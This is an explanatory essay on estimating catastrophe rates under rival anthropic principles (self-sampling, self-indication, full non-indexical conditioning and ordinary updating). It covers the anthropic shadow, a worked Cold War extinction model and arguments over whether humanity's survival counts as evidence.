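# Estimating catastrophe rates when anthropic principles disagree

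## The anthropic principles and the catastrophe-rate question

Risk analysts estimate the danger from asteroid impacts, supervolcanic eruptions and similar disasters partly by counting how often they have happened before. The Earth's record cannot include a disaster that ended humanity, because nobody would be here to read it. Tegmark and Bostrom (2005) note in *How unlikely is a doomsday catastrophe?* that observers can only ever find that their own species has survived so far, whatever the true danger. Analysts must therefore decide how much evidence this clean record provides about the risk before they can estimate it.

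Anthropic principles are rules for reasoning from the fact that one exists, and at a particular place and time. The physicist Brandon Carter introduced the term in 1974 for the principle that the conditions necessary for our presence restrict what we can expect to observe. Bostrom (2002), in *Anthropic Bias*, counted more than thirty "anthropic principles" in the literature, many of them too muddled to use. Four ways of reasoning matter for catastrophe rates, and they can yield different estimates from the same record of past catastrophes.

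### Rates, likelihoods and odds

A catastrophe rate is the objective chance of a given kind of catastrophe per unit of time. It differs from the frequency in the record as a coin's chance of heads differs from the share of heads in ten tosses. Lethality is the chance that one such catastrophe permanently ends all observers on the planet. An observer is anyone able to consider the evidence in question, though which beings qualify is disputed. Rate and lethality can vary independently. *Anthropic Shadow* (Ćirković, Sandberg and Bostrom, 2010) gives the example of an eruption on the scale of Toba, the Indonesian supervolcano, with an even chance of happening in a given million years and a one-in-ten chance that humanity survives it. Its lethality is 0.9, so the chance of a lethal eruption in that period is 0.45.

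Estimating a rate from a record requires three more terms. Suppose a newcomer to a valley thinks it equally probable that rain falls there on one day in ten or on one day in two. These starting probabilities are her prior. Four days then pass without rain. The likelihood of a hypothesis is the probability of the evidence if that hypothesis is true. Here it is 0.9 to the fourth power, about 0.66, for the drier climate, and 0.5 to the fourth power, about 0.06, for the wetter one. Her posterior odds are the ratio of the two hypotheses' probabilities after she takes the evidence into account. She multiplies the prior odds by the ratio of the likelihoods and gets about 10.5 to 1 for the drier climate. The frequency of rain in her record is zero, but the rate is above zero under both hypotheses. If she had started at ten to one in favour of the wetter climate, because the valley is full of ferns,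 the same four days would have brought her only to roughly even odds.

This case involves no anthropic reasoning, because the newcomer would have been there to record rain if it had fallen. People disagree about whether the calculation still holds when the event, unlike rain, would have killed her.

### The anthropic shadow

Ćirković and colleagues argue that it does not hold, at least without a correction. Catastrophes above some severity wipe out all observers and the conditions in which new ones could evolve, so nobody can find their traces. The limit is tightest for the recent past, because life needs time to recover. The impact that ended the age of the dinosaurs did not prevent human evolution, but the same impact a few million years ago might have. On a chart of severity against time, these limits form what the paper calls the "anthropic compatibility boundary", and the region beyond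 it is the anthropic shadow. Every past event we can count lies on our side of the boundary, whereas future events can fall on either side. Ćirković (2007) had already pointed out in *Evolutionary Catastrophes and the Goldilocks Problem* that we can expect a large catastrophe tomorrow but cannot expect to find traces of one from yesterday. The 2010 paper concludes that recorded frequencies systematically understate the rates of potentially lethal events, by a factor of 5.5 in the Toba illustration. For events certain to kill everyone, it concludes that we should have "no confidence in historically based probability estimates".

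The claim covers only hazards that could have destroyed our species or its ancestors, that remain quite uncertain, and whose estimated frequency rests mainly on traces found on Earth, limits that its critics sometimes overlook. Impacts, supervolcanoes, nearby supernovae and gamma-ray bursts, and very strong solar flares all qualify to some degree. The claim does not cover telescopic surveys of asteroids, because the possibility that one could have hit us does not hide those now in orbit. Where the claim applies, the bias adds to ordinary losses of evidence, such as those from erosion.

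Thomas (2024), in *Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow*, rejects the correction altogether. He holds that what we ought to believe depends on the evidence we have, even if we could not easily have had other evidence. He also notes that a full analysis depends on contested choices about how to reason from one's own existence, which the small literature on the shadow does not explicitly discuss. An assessor who multiplies a rate by a shadow correction may therefore be relying on an unstated premise.

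### Four ways to reason from one's existence

Bostrom gave the self-sampling assumption (SSA) its standard form. Under SSA, you reason as if a world were first picked at random, in proportion to its prior probability, and you were then picked at random from the observers of your reference class in that world. The reference class is the set of observers you count yourself among, such as all humans or all intelligent beings anywhere. For example, suppose a hundred prisoners are in separate cells, ninety blue on the outside and ten red, and each must guess the colour of their own cell. It seems right for each to be 90% confident in blue, and if they all bet on blue, ninety win. This holds however they came to be in their cells. Bostrom uses the random draw to set probabilities, without claiming that souls are actually assigned to bodies.

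Bostrom had a scientific reason for wanting such a rule. In a big enough universe, someone makes every possible observation, including wildly false readings of the sky caused by faulty instruments or chance. The fact that someone made an observation then does not support one cosmology over another. But most observations are not flukes, so a person who reasons as if they were a random observer can still trust the data.

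The rule becomes uncomfortable when hypotheses differ over how many observers there will ever be. This is the doomsday argument, which John Leslie developed and credited to Carter. *The doomsday argument and the number of possible observers* (Olum 2002) describes a version with two possible futures, one in which 200 billion humans ever live and one in which 200 trillion do. We are roughly the 60 billionth. A random draw from 200 billion people is a thousand times as likely to land on any given early birth rank as a random draw from 200 trillion. Someone who reasons by SSA, with all humans as the reference class, must therefore take the odds they had given the short future after studying asteroids and volcanoes and multiply them by a thousand.

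The result also depends on the reference class. A time-indexed reference class includes only observers who live at the same stage of their planet's history as you, so it excludes the trillions of later people and the doomsday argument fails. The philosopher Joseph Carlsmith, in *Learning from the fact that you exist*, illustrates the problem with a coin toss. Heads creates one person in a white room and nine chimpanzees in a jungle, while tails creates ten people in white rooms. You wake in a white room. SSA gives heads a probability of 1/11 if chimpanzees belong to your reference class and 1/2 if they do not. Bostrom compares the choice of class to the choice of a prior, which many statisticians accept as partly a matter of judgement. The statistician Radford Neal (2006), in *Puzzles of Anthropic Reasoning Resolved Using Full Non-indexical Conditioning*, replies that a prior expresses beliefs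 about the world and a reference class does not, so the choice of class should not change our beliefs about facts. Neal's objection is hard for a risk assessor to answer, because no geological finding could show which class is correct.

Olum and Carlsmith prefer the self-indication assumption (SIA), under which you weight each possible world by the number of observers in it who might be you. *On the Likelihood of Observing Extragalactic Civilizations* (2020) explains that if you had not made your observation, you would have been another member of the reference class under SSA, but would not have existed under SIA.

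A thought experiment of Bostrom's puts numbers on this. A machine in an otherwise empty world tosses a fair coin. On tails it makes one room with a black-bearded man inside. On heads it makes two rooms, one with a black-bearded man and one with a white-bearded man. You wake in the dark, unable to see your beard. Under SSA the probability of tails is 1/2. Under SIA heads gets double weight, because on heads there are two men you might be, and tails falls to 1/3. Then the lights come on and your beard is black. That was certain on tails and an even chance on heads, so tails rises to 2/3 under SSA and to 1/2 under SIA. Learning that your beard is black works like learning that you were born early in human history: it fits both hypotheses but favours the one with fewer people. SIA starts with a tilt the other way, and the two shifts cancel exactly. In Olum's example the long future gets a thousand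 times the weight before the doomsday argument takes the same factor back. (Bostrom and Neal use the name SIA for the opening tilt alone and write SSA+SIA for the whole procedure. Carlsmith's usage, in which SIA names the whole, is simpler, because the reference class cancels out of the combination.)

SIA has troubling consequences when there is no second shift. Bostrom imagines physicists in the year 2100 with two surviving theories of everything, equally supported by the evidence. One implies a trillion trillion observers in the cosmos, the other a trillion trillion trillion. The physicists are preparing a simple experiment to decide between them when a "presumptuous philosopher" tells them not to bother, because the more populous theory is already about a trillion times more likely to be true. Neal adds that such a philosopher would still believe that theory after the experiment went against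 it, since the chance of a botched or fraudulent experiment is far greater than one in a trillion. Worse, if one theory makes the universe infinite and the other does not, SIA gives the infinite one a probability of one without any experiment. Bostrom rejects SIA on these grounds. Carlsmith (2022), in *A Stranger Priority?*, concedes that both results are bad but still thinks SSA is worse. In one of his examples, SSA implies that a person who firmly intends to create a vast population if a rolling boulder hits a puppy should expect the boulder to leap aside.

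Neal wants to do without both assumptions. Under his full non-indexical conditioning (FNC), you update on the fact that someone with exactly your memories exists, and ignore the fact that this person is you. One of his examples shows why the memories must be exactly yours. You are a subject in an experiment with anywhere from 1 to 20 subjects, each number equally probable beforehand. You toss a coin three times and get heads, tails, tails. If you update only on the fact that some subject got that sequence, 20 subjects become about seven times as probable as one. Neal thinks this answer is wrong because it leaves out evidence. You also know that the subject who got the sequence has your age, hair colour, schooling and taste in food. Any one subject has only a minute chance of matching all that, so the chance that somebody matches it is almost exactly proportional to the number of subjects,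 and 20 subjects become 20 times as probable as one. SIA gives the same figure, and the FNC calculation doesn't use a reference class.

The match with SIA holds only while duplicates of you are improbable. In a large enough universe, somebody with your exact memories is almost certain to exist whichever theory is true, so that person's existence no longer helps to tell the theories apart. Neal's main response is to consider only universes that may be very large but probably contain no such duplicates, and to warn against thought experiments pushed to extremes. This restriction is a real drawback, because the most favoured cosmological theories when Bostrom wrote implied an infinite universe.

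The simplest option is ordinary Bayesian updating, which treats survival like any other observation, as the newcomer treated her dry days, without assuming that you are a random sample of observers. Stuart Armstrong has argued for it in several essays. In *Non-poisonous cake*, a coin is equally likely to be fair, biased to heads or biased to tails. Suppose a biased coin lands on its favoured side three times in four. Someone tosses the coin and covers it, you eat a cake, and then you see that the coin landed tails. The probability is now 1/2 that the coin is tails-biased, 1/3 that it is fair and 1/6 that it is heads-biased. Next you learn that if the coin had landed heads, the cake would have been poisoned and you would never have seen the result. Armstrong argues that this should not change your probabilities. In his *Practical Guide to Anthropics*, he tells readers to use SIA, by which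 he means forgetting its definition and updating on their own existence in the conventional way.

Thomas ends up with much the same practice. He holds that in normal situations people should match their beliefs to the known chances, and that it would be unfortunate if everyday reasoning about coins depended on how many people a toss might bring into being. Survival still doesn't prove that an activity is safe. In *datasets that change the odds you exist*, the blogger Dynomight considers a hobbyist who juggles chainsaws every weekend for a few months without an accident and declares the hobby harmless. Those months are evidence of safety, but far too little to outweigh what everyone already knew about chainsaws. The ordinary approach is also limited in scope. Armstrong's advice explicitly excludes cases with exact copies of the reasoner, so an assessor needs another rule for those.

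### Why the choice remains open

Experiments cannot easily decide among the principles, because their defenders can agree on every observation and still disagree about what it supports. The debate therefore relies on thought experiments, and a principle that handles one well tends to handle another badly. In the Sleeping Beauty problem, a woman wakes once if a coin lands heads and twice if it lands tails, with no memory of the first waking when the second comes. On waking, she must say how probable heads is. SIA and FNC give 1/3, and SSA as its defenders have usually applied it gives 1/2. Neal finds the case for 1/3 conclusive, partly because of how bets would turn out. But that answer gives extra weight to the world with more wakings, and the same kind of step leads to the presumptuous philosopher problem. Carlsmith admits that SIA's good results seem closely tied to some of its bad ones,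 and he leaves room for an undiscovered "Anthropic Theory X" that would be better than both SIA and SSA. Ćirković, in *Is Many Likelier than Few?*, finds the arguments for SIA flawed or at best inconclusive, but grants that the whole field has struggled with what counts as an observer.

Assessors can't wait for the dispute over anthropic principles to be settled, but they can already answer some questions because the principles agree on them. In another of Carlsmith's coin examples, ten people exist whichever way the coin lands. On heads, one gets a red jacket and nine get blue; on tails, all ten get red. You see that yours is red. SSA (with all ten people in the reference class), SIA and FNC all give heads a probability of 1/11, as does an ordinary update on the jacket's colour. Under SSA, a random member of the reference class had a one-in-ten chance of red on heads and was certain of it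 on tails. Under SIA, ten times as many people could be you on tails. Under FNC, someone with your exact memories, including of the jacket, was ten times as likely to exist on tails.

Some work on catastrophe has already used agreement of this kind as a test. In *Apocalypse Now?*, Simpson (2016) reworked the doomsday argument to allow for uncertainty about how observers are spread across space, and estimated global catastrophic risk at about 0.2% per year for the coming century whether he assumed SSA or SIA. The figure depends on his model, and he checked only two of the four principles. Agreement was easy to reach in the jacket case because the number of people was the same on heads and tails. Hypotheses about catastrophe rates imply different numbers of observers, because on a more dangerous planet observers are less likely to last as long as we have, and fewer are likely to come afterwards.

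## How to compute a catastrophe rate under each principle

An assessor can use the same calculation for all four principles. She lists the possible histories, gives each a prior probability, multiplies that probability by a weight that depends on her evidence, and adds up the results for each candidate catastrophe rate. Only the weight differs between principles, so repeating the calculation for all four takes little extra time, and it shows whether the choice of principle affects her estimate.

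### Listing histories and weighting them

The list must consist of complete possible histories, each covering everyone who ever lives in it, past and future. A hypothesis about a chance, such as "one eruption in ten kills everybody", is compatible with many histories, some with an extinction and some without. The assessor breaks each hypothesis down into its histories because the number of people differs between them. The prior of a history is the prior of the hypothesis multiplied by the chance of that history if the hypothesis is true.

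She bases these priors on geology, physics and other ordinary evidence. She leaves out the fact that she exists and lives when she does, because the weights will account for it. *Multiple Universes and Self-Locating Evidence* (Isaacs, Hawthorne and Sanford Russell, 2022) points out that such priors cannot be anyone's actual earlier beliefs, since it is hard to imagine a thinker with no opinion on whether thinkers exist. They serve as a baseline for measuring what the evidence adds.

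Next she counts people. In each history, let D be the set of observers who have exactly her evidence and let C be the reference class. |D| and |C| are the numbers of observers in each set. The four weights are:

| Principle | Weight of a history |
|---|---|
| SSA | number in D divided by number in C |
| SIA | number in D |
| FNC | 1 if D contains anyone, otherwise 0 |
| Ordinary updating | 1 if the evidence is true of Earth, otherwise 0 |

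A history in which C is empty gets no weight under SSA. The assessor multiplies each history's prior by its weight and adds up the products under each hypothesis. The ratio of two hypotheses' totals is their posterior odds.

Neal derives the weights for SSA and SIA from Bayes's rule. Take two hypotheses, A and B, that are equally probable beforehand and that each fix the sizes of D and C. Under SSA, the probability that a random member of the reference class has your evidence is |D|/|C|, so the posterior odds are

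(|D|/|C| in A) : (|D|/|C| in B).

SIA first multiplies the prior of each hypothesis by its own |C|. That cancels the |C| underneath, and the odds become

(|D| in A) : (|D| in B).

This holds for any reference class wide enough to include everyone who could have had your evidence.

Isaacs and colleagues give an example in which the principles produce different weights. Three worlds are possible, each with a prior of 1/3. World 1 contains one person, in a black room. World 2 contains one person, in a white room. World 3 contains two people in black rooms and one in a white room. You find yourself in a black room, which rules out World 2. Under SSA, with everyone in the reference class, World 1 has a weight of 1 and World 3 a weight of 2/3, so their probabilities are 3/5 and 2/5. Under SIA, the weights are 1 and 2, so the probabilities are 1/3 and 2/3. Ordinary updating gives no answer until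 someone specifies which room in World 3 would be yours. This problem seldom arises for a risk assessor, because she knows she is on Earth and can ask what happened there.

SSA and SIA disagree about whether to divide by |C|. *The doomsday argument and the number of possible observers* describes two experiments in which an experimenter tosses a fair coin, then fills ten numbered rooms if it lands heads and a thousand if it lands tails. SIA is plainly right for the first experiment, where she draws all her subjects at random from a huge pool. If you find yourself in a room, tails has a probability of 0.99, because tails made it a hundred times as likely that she would pick you. If you then learn that your room is among the first ten, the probability of tails falls back to 1/2. SSA is plainly right for the second experiment, where she has promised you a place whatever happens. Being in a room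 then leaves the probability of tails at 1/2, and learning that yours is among the first ten raises the probability of heads to 0.99.

Olum thinks coming into existence resembles the random draw, because everyone in the random version can reason in the same way, whereas the promise is made to only some people and could not have been made to all thousand. The philosopher Roger White, quoted by Isaacs and colleagues, doubts that there is a pool of "possible beings" from which the real ones were picked. Neither argument is decisive, so the assessor should keep both weights in her calculation.

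### How detailed the evidence must be

The weight for FNC is the easiest of the four to misapply, though it looks the simplest. One mistake is to give a world a weight of 1 just because somebody in it has your evidence. In the three-room example, somebody is in a black room in World 1 and in World 3, so this rule gives each world a probability of 1/2. Isaacs and colleagues call the rule Compartmentalized Conditionalization and show that it goes wrong when the evidence is thin. Suppose three people certainly exist and someone tosses a coin. On heads, one person sees a red light and two see green. On tails, two see red and one sees green. If you see red, tails should become twice as probable as heads, but the rule leaves the odds even because somebody sees red either way.

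In another of their cases, either one person exists in a black room or two people exist in separate black rooms, with equal probability. Each person then tosses a coin. Before you look at your coin, the rule gives a probability of 1/2 that you are alone. After you look, it gives 2/5, whether the coin landed heads or tails. With ten tosses, the probability falls almost to 1/3, which is the answer SIA gives from the start. The rule is a poor guide because you know before looking that your probability of being alone will fall.

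The remedy is to include every memory from the outset, as Neal did in the experiment with up to 20 subjects. Nobody can write out histories in that much detail, so the assessor uses coarser ones and replaces the 1 or 0 with the probability that someone in the history has her memories. If n people might have them, each with a minute chance ε, that probability is 1 − (1 − ε)ⁿ, or almost exactly nε when nε is small. In the three-room example, there is one chance of a match in World 1 and two in World 3, so FNC properly applied agrees with SIA on 1/3 and 2/3. If the hypotheses also differ on the probability that a given person has her memories, she uses a separate ε for each hypothesis.

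Brewer, Lewis and Goodman (2026), in *On the foundations of anthropic reasoning*, relate SSA to FNC by computing the probability that a reasoner called Alice exists, with all her memories, and is then picked in a random draw from the reference class. This is the probability that someone with Alice's memories exists, which is the FNC term, multiplied by the probability of drawing her given that she exists, which is 1/N in a class of N people. If Alice's memories include her place in the birth order, only one position in history could be hers. For any history long enough to include that position, FNC gives ε and SSA gives ε/N, so the two differ only by a factor of 1/N when the evidence picks out a single person.

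The meaning of the extra factor is open to argument. Neal says that it makes sense only if each person has a unique "essence" beyond their memories and somehow knows which essence is theirs, and he would rather not assume this. Brewer and colleagues offer a less mystical reading, in which a professor writes a program to analyse its user's memories. If the universe contains N observers, the professor cannot predict which of them will use it. This makes the factor intelligible, but it doesn't show that someone who already knows who she is should reason from the professor's position.

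Brewer and colleagues also allow less detailed evidence, such as "I am a human observer", as long as the assessor draws no conclusions more detailed than the evidence. In the Cold War model that follows, the assessor only needs to know that they live after a Cold War.

### A model of the Cold War

Suppose a Cold War between nuclear rivals has either a 99% chance of ending in human extinction (high risk) or a 10% chance (low risk). The two risk levels are equally likely, and there is independently a 50% chance that a Cold War happens at all, so each of the four combinations has a prior of 1/4. There is one inhabited planet. A billion people live before the time when a Cold War might happen, and another billion live after it unless humanity has gone extinct. The model leaves out the people who live through the Cold War itself.

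The quantity to estimate is the chance of extinction per Cold War. It is a catastrophe rate in which a single standoff serves as the unit of time and the catastrophe has a lethality of 1. The two combinations that include a Cold War each split into an extinction and a survival, so there are six complete histories:

| History | Prior | People who ever live | People living after a Cold War |
|---|---|---|---|
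| High risk, Cold War, extinction | 0.2475 | 1 billion | 0 |
| High risk, Cold War, survival | 0.0025 | 2 billion | 1 billion |
| Low risk, Cold War, extinction | 0.025 | 1 billion | 0 |
| Low risk, Cold War, survival | 0.225 | 2 billion | 1 billion |
| High risk, no Cold War | 0.25 | 2 billion | 0 |
| Low risk, no Cold War | 0.25 | 2 billion | 0 |

The first calculation uses SSA with all humans as the reference class. An assessor who knows only that she is one of the people in this world, and not when she lives, learns nothing about the risk, because every history contains people. She therefore gives high risk a probability of 1/2. She then learns that she lives after a Cold War, which rules out the four histories that contain nobody in that position. In each of the other two, half of all the people who ever live are in that position, so each history has a weight of 1/2. The products are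 0.00125 for high risk and 0.1125 for low risk, which gives odds of 90 to 1 for low risk.

Under SIA, before the assessor knows when she lives, she multiplies the probability of each history by its total population. In billions, the products sum to 0.7525 for high risk and 0.975 for low risk. High risk therefore has a probability of 43.6%, which is below one half because high-risk worlds are more likely to lose their second billion people. When she learns that she lives after a Cold War, she weights the two surviving histories by the billion people who share that evidence. The odds are again 0.225 to 0.0025, or 90 to 1, in favor of low risk. Survival multiplied the odds on low risk by 90 under SSA but by only about 69 under SIA, because the odds under SIA already favored low risk.

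Under FNC the assessor conditions on all her memories at once, so she has no earlier stage to compare. Each surviving history has a billion people who each have the same chance ε of having her memories. The probability that someone has them is therefore the same in both histories and cancels, leaving odds of 90 to 1.

The ordinary calculation is the shortest. Its evidence is that Earth had a Cold War and humanity survived it. A Cold War was equally probable on both hypotheses, but survival had a probability of 0.9 on low risk and 0.01 on high risk. The evidence therefore favors low risk by a factor of 90. Thomas would treat survival the same way as a run of coin tosses.

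All four principles therefore give high risk a probability of 1 in 91, or about 1.1%. To estimate the rate, the assessor averages the two candidate chances of extinction, weighting each by its probability. Before she accounts for survival, the expected chance of extinction in a Cold War is 54.5%. Afterwards it is 99% times 1/91 plus 10% times 90/91, or about 11%. If a second Cold War would carry the same risk as the first, she would estimate its risk at 11% under every principle. The agreement doesn't depend on the numbers chosen. If she had started at ten to one in favour of high risk, she would have ended at nine to one in favour of low risk under all four principles. With a longer list of candidate rates, she would follow the same steps for each and average over all of them.

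Under SSA, the proportion of observers who share your evidence has to be calculated within each history and then averaged across histories. Isaacs and colleagues write that self-sampling favours a hypothesis according to the expected value of this proportion. Skipping the list of histories and comparing average populations gives the wrong answer. Given a Cold War, the expected number of people living afterwards is 0.01 billion out of an expected total of 1.01 billion under the high-risk hypothesis, and 0.9 billion out of 1.9 billion under the low-risk hypothesis. Dividing one fraction by the other favours the low-risk hypothesis by about 48 to 1, but the correct ratio is 90 to 1.

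### When the principles must agree

The Cold War result follows because the two histories in the table that fit the evidence contain equal numbers of people who share that evidence, and equal numbers of people overall. The extinct histories have different populations, but they are ruled out under every principle. An assessor can check any model for the same two equalities.

The general test for whether the principles agree is easiest to state with evidence detailed enough to pick out one person. SIA, SSA, FNC and ordinary updating all give the same posterior if every history that fits the evidence contains exactly one observer with that evidence, that observer is on Earth, and the reference class has the same total number of observers in every such history. SIA, FNC and ordinary updating then give each of these histories a weight of 1 and every other history a weight of 0. SSA gives each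 of these histories a weight of 1 divided by the common total, which cancels when the assessor takes the odds.

If the totals differ and the other conditions hold, SIA, FNC and ordinary updating still agree exactly. Only SSA gives different odds, and they differ by at most the ratio of the largest total to the smallest. Let S and T be the sums of the priors of the fitting histories under the two hypotheses, so that the other three principles give odds of S to T. SSA divides each prior by the total for its history. If the totals range from m to M, the SSA sum lies between S/M and S/m for the first hypothesis and between T/M and T/m for the second, so the SSA odds are within a factor of M/m of S to T. They differ by the full factor only if every fitting history under one hypothesis has total m and every fitting history under the other has total M.

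If the assessor in the same model instead lives on the eve of the Cold War, she knows that it is about to begin but not how it will end. The extinct histories then fit her evidence too, so the totals are one billion in some fitting histories and two billion in others. SIA, FNC and ordinary updating give even odds between high and low risk. SSA favors high risk by about 1.8 to 1, just inside the limit of 2, which is a small doomsday argument. When her descendants look back on the Cold War, their evidence rules out the extinct histories, and the principles no longer disagree.

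An assessor can use the limit to see how much the choice of principle could change her odds. If the totals in her fitting histories differ by no more than a factor of two, odds of 90 to 1 could end up anywhere between 45 to 1 and 180 to 1 under SSA, and her uncertainty about her priors may well be larger than that. The factor can be enormous when some histories have very long futures or many inhabited planets.

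The condition on people with your evidence also matters. Suppose two billion people live after the Cold War in the low-risk history and one billion in the high-risk history, and the assessor doesn't know how many people are alive. SIA and FNC then double the odds on low risk to 180 to 1. SSA gives 120 to 1, and ordinary updating on survival alone still gives 90 to 1. In practice, this condition is easier to satisfy than the one on totals. Assessors know roughly how many people are alive today, so a history with a different present population doesn't fit their evidence. But they don't know how many people will be born in the future, and those people count towards the total if the reference class includes them.

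The SSA figure also depends on who is in the reference class. Suppose the assessor is on the eve of the Cold War. If the class is time-indexed and contains only people living before the war, it has a billion members in every history, and the SSA odds return to 1 to 1. A much wider class has almost the same effect. If it includes another 98 billion beings elsewhere who exist whatever happens on Earth, the totals are 99 billion and 100 billion, and the odds are about 1.01 to 1. For an assessor after the Cold War, none of these choices makes a difference.

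Brewer and colleagues argue that the reference class problem is only apparent. Suppose Alice was born in Wales and wants to estimate the Welsh share of the combined population of Wales and the United States. If she widens her reference class to all of the United Kingdom and North America, the likelihood is multiplied by the share of that larger population living in Wales or the United States. This doesn't change her estimate if her prior treats the two shares as unrelated. But when estimating risk on the eve of the Cold War, the corresponding shares are related, because humans make up a larger share of the widened class in the histories where they survive. Widening the class therefore changes the risk estimate. Brewer and colleagues say such dependence is normal in the problems they study, which weakens their claim for catastrophe rates.

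Neal offers a test that at least rules out some narrow reference classes. Suppose there are two types of observer, X and Y, and two equally probable theories. On theory A there are 10 of each type, and on theory B there are 10 Xs and 100 Ys. Each X is paired with a Y, and the two share everything they know. Under SSA, an X whose reference class contains only Xs stays at even odds, because she was certain to have a partner on either theory. Her partner, whose reference class contains only Ys, favours theory A by 10 to 1, because he was certain to be paired on theory A but had only one chance in ten on theory B. They therefore cannot agree, even though they have the same information. If both use a class that includes both types, each arrives at 5.5 to 1 for theory A. Under SIA, both stay at even odds whichever class they use. An assessor who uses SSA therefore needs a class wide enough to include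 everyone she would expect to agree with after sharing all their evidence, though Neal notes that it can be hard to know who that includes.

### A precedent from cosmology

Isaacs and colleagues used agreement among rival principles to defend an argument for a multiverse. Physics suggests that a universe with laws like ours had only a slim chance of containing life. Many people take this as evidence for a multiverse, in which life was likely to arise somewhere. Ian Hacking and Roger White replied that life in our own universe is no evidence of others, just as a double six on this roll of the dice is no evidence of earlier rolls. Isaacs and colleagues answered by applying three rules to the same toy model, which has either one universe or four, each holding at most one person, in a room of one of four colours. If each universe has a one-in-ten chance of containing anybody, finding yourself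 in a black room raises the odds on four universes by a factor of 3.8 under Compartmentalized Conditionalization, 4 under SIA and 3.4 under SSA. If every universe is certain to contain somebody, the factors are 2.7, 4 and 1, so the rules no longer all favour four universes.

They also proved a general result that covers rules not yet proposed. If the chance of life in a single universe is p, any rule that meets their conditions must favour a multiverse of fewer than 1/p universes over a single universe. One of their conditions is that the contents of different universes are independent, which they admit is an idealisation. Larger multiverses require a further assumption, which they do not think holds in general. The theorem also shows only which hypothesis the evidence favours, whereas a risk assessor needs a number.

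One of the proposed conditions fixes the odds between the two histories in the Cold War model in which humanity survives. It requires that if two possible worlds contain the same observers with the same evidence, the evidence cannot favour one over the other. The two histories meet this description because they differ only in how dangerous the standoff was. Any rule that satisfies the condition must therefore keep their prior ratio of 0.225 to 0.0025, or 90 to 1. Anyone who reaches different odds from the same priors would have to explain why two histories that look identical to everyone living in them should be treated differently.

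## Whether our own survival counts as evidence

In all the calculations for the Cold War model, the assessor gives survival a probability of 0.9 if the risk was low and 0.01 if it was high, which produces the odds of 90 to 1. Some writers on catastrophe reject this step. They argue that survivors could only have found that they had survived, so both probabilities should be 1. The odds between high and low risk would then stay even, and the estimated chance of extinction in another Cold War would be 54.5% instead of 11%.

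### The argument that survival teaches nothing

The full argument has four premises:

1. If a catastrophe had ended humanity, nobody would be here to examine the record.
2. Anyone who does examine the record will therefore find that humanity survived, whether the catastrophe rate is high or low.
3. An observation favours one hypothesis over another only if the two give it different probabilities.
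4. In working out those probabilities, we should take it as given that somebody is here to look.

It follows that survival has a probability of 1 under every hypothesis and favours none of them. In a passage that Thomas quotes, Tegmark and Bostrom concluded that if intelligent observers take at least 4.6 billion years to arise, Earth's survival for that long does not let us reject, even with 99% confidence, the hypothesis that something sterilises a typical region of space every thousand years. If so, our own region has escaped by luck about 4.6 million times in a row. Similar reasoning led Ćirković and colleagues to distrust historical estimates for catastrophes that nobody could survive.

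Most of this is hard to dispute. The weak point is the instruction to take our presence as given, which its defenders usually support with analogies. In the best-known one, from the physicist Arthur Eddington, you want to know whether the fish in a pond are mostly large or mostly small. You net a large fish and start to think that most are large, but then notice that any small fish would have escaped through the holes in the net. The catch would have been large whatever was in the pond, so it isn't evidence that most of the fish are large. *A Primer on the Anthropic Principle* adds a further filter on our data, which is that somebody has to be there to have them.

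Thomas adds a medical example. David looks for ten centenarians who eat a Mediterranean diet and finds that none of them has had a fatal heart attack in a hundred years. This is no reason to recommend the diet, because he would probably have found ten such people even if the diet were quite unhealthy.

Thomas accepts both verdicts but replies that they depend on how the sample came about. If someone who knew the pond had designed the net to catch every fish in it, the large holes would be strong evidence that the pond has no small fish. If David had picked his ten people at random when they were young, and all ten had reached 100, that would be good evidence for the diet. Neither the redesigned net nor the original could have held a small fish, yet the conclusions differ. So the fact that you could not have made a different observation does not by itself block the inference.

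Humanity's case looks more like the cohort that David picked young, because whether anyone would be living here now depended partly on the catastrophe rate. Nobody searched for a planet that had survived and then put us on it. Someone who argues that our survival is not evidence can make us resemble the centenarians by assuming many inhabited planets and a time-indexed reference class, so that we are a random draw from survivors, but their conclusion then depends on the choice of reference class.

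The philosopher Kotzen (2012), in *Selection Biases in Likelihood Arguments*, gives a rule that covers all these cases. He changes the fishing story so that a research assistant who knows the pond chooses the net. If most of the fish are large, the assistant brings a net with large holes, and if most are small, a net with small holes. You know about this habit. The assistant hands you a net with large holes and you catch a large fish. Once you know about the holes, the catch adds nothing, but the holes themselves are evidence that most of the fish are large. To count everything, you multiply two probabilities under each hypothesis H, where the bar means "given":

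P(net and catch | H) = P(catch | net and H) × P(net | H).

In Eddington's story the last factor is the same for both kinds of pond, so leaving it out doesn't change the result. After a Cold War, that factor is the probability that anyone is here to look, which is 0.9 under low risk and 0.01 under high risk. Anyone who is here to look is certain to find that humanity survived, so the first factor is 1 in both cases, and multiplying the two factors gives 90 to 1 again. The argument that survival is not evidence leaves out the last factor.

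Kotzen also sees no principled place to stop once we begin taking facts about our observations as given. One fact about the process that produced the large fish is that it produced a large fish. If we take that as given too, the catch has a probability of 1 under every hypothesis, and so does every other observation. Kotzen avoids this problem because, under his own rule, information about the process counts as ordinary evidence.

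Brewer and colleagues, whose framework also counts the reasoner's existence as data, point out that anyone who starts by assuming they exist must already have accounted for it in their prior. An assessor may therefore take survival as given only if her prior already favours the safer hypotheses. She can't use a prior based on geology or physics alone and then treat survival as certain.

Two of Kotzen's cases count against the view that you must take your own survival as given. In one, which he takes from Leslie, you face a firing squad whose members either intend to miss you or are shooting at random in your general direction. You survive, and Kotzen thinks this is plainly some evidence that they intended to miss. If you must take your survival as given, it is no evidence for you, although it is evidence for a bystander who watched the same event. In the other case, doctors put the newly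 fertilised egg that became you in a dish, then either stored it carefully or threw it around the laboratory. Your existence years later supports careful storage. This case matters for catastrophe rates because many of the dangers in Earth's past threatened our ancestors before there were any humans, so they affected whether we would come to exist at all. Kotzen admits that a determined opponent could reject his verdict on both cases.

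### Witnesses who would have lived

Thomas's main argument includes a counterpart to the bystander at the firing squad. In his example, Jill lives on Mars, whose population was never in danger, and her contemporary Jack lives on Earth, where each past eruption might have killed everyone. Jill studies Earth's history and finds that no eruption did. She could have found a dead planet, so nobody would tell her to ignore what she found on the grounds that she could not have observed anything else.

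Jack and Jill can then share what they know. Both know how eruptions work, what has happened on both planets and that both of them exist. Each also knows "I am either Jack or Jill." The only relevant knowledge they cannot share is Jack's knowledge that he is Jack and Jill's that she is Jill. The argument therefore assumes that this knowledge has no bearing on the eruption rate. Thomas defends the assumption by noting that, whatever the rate, the shared evidence leaves exactly two possibilities about who you are. If they are equally probable, "I am Jack" has a probability of 1/2 at every rate, so learning it does not change the probability of any rate.

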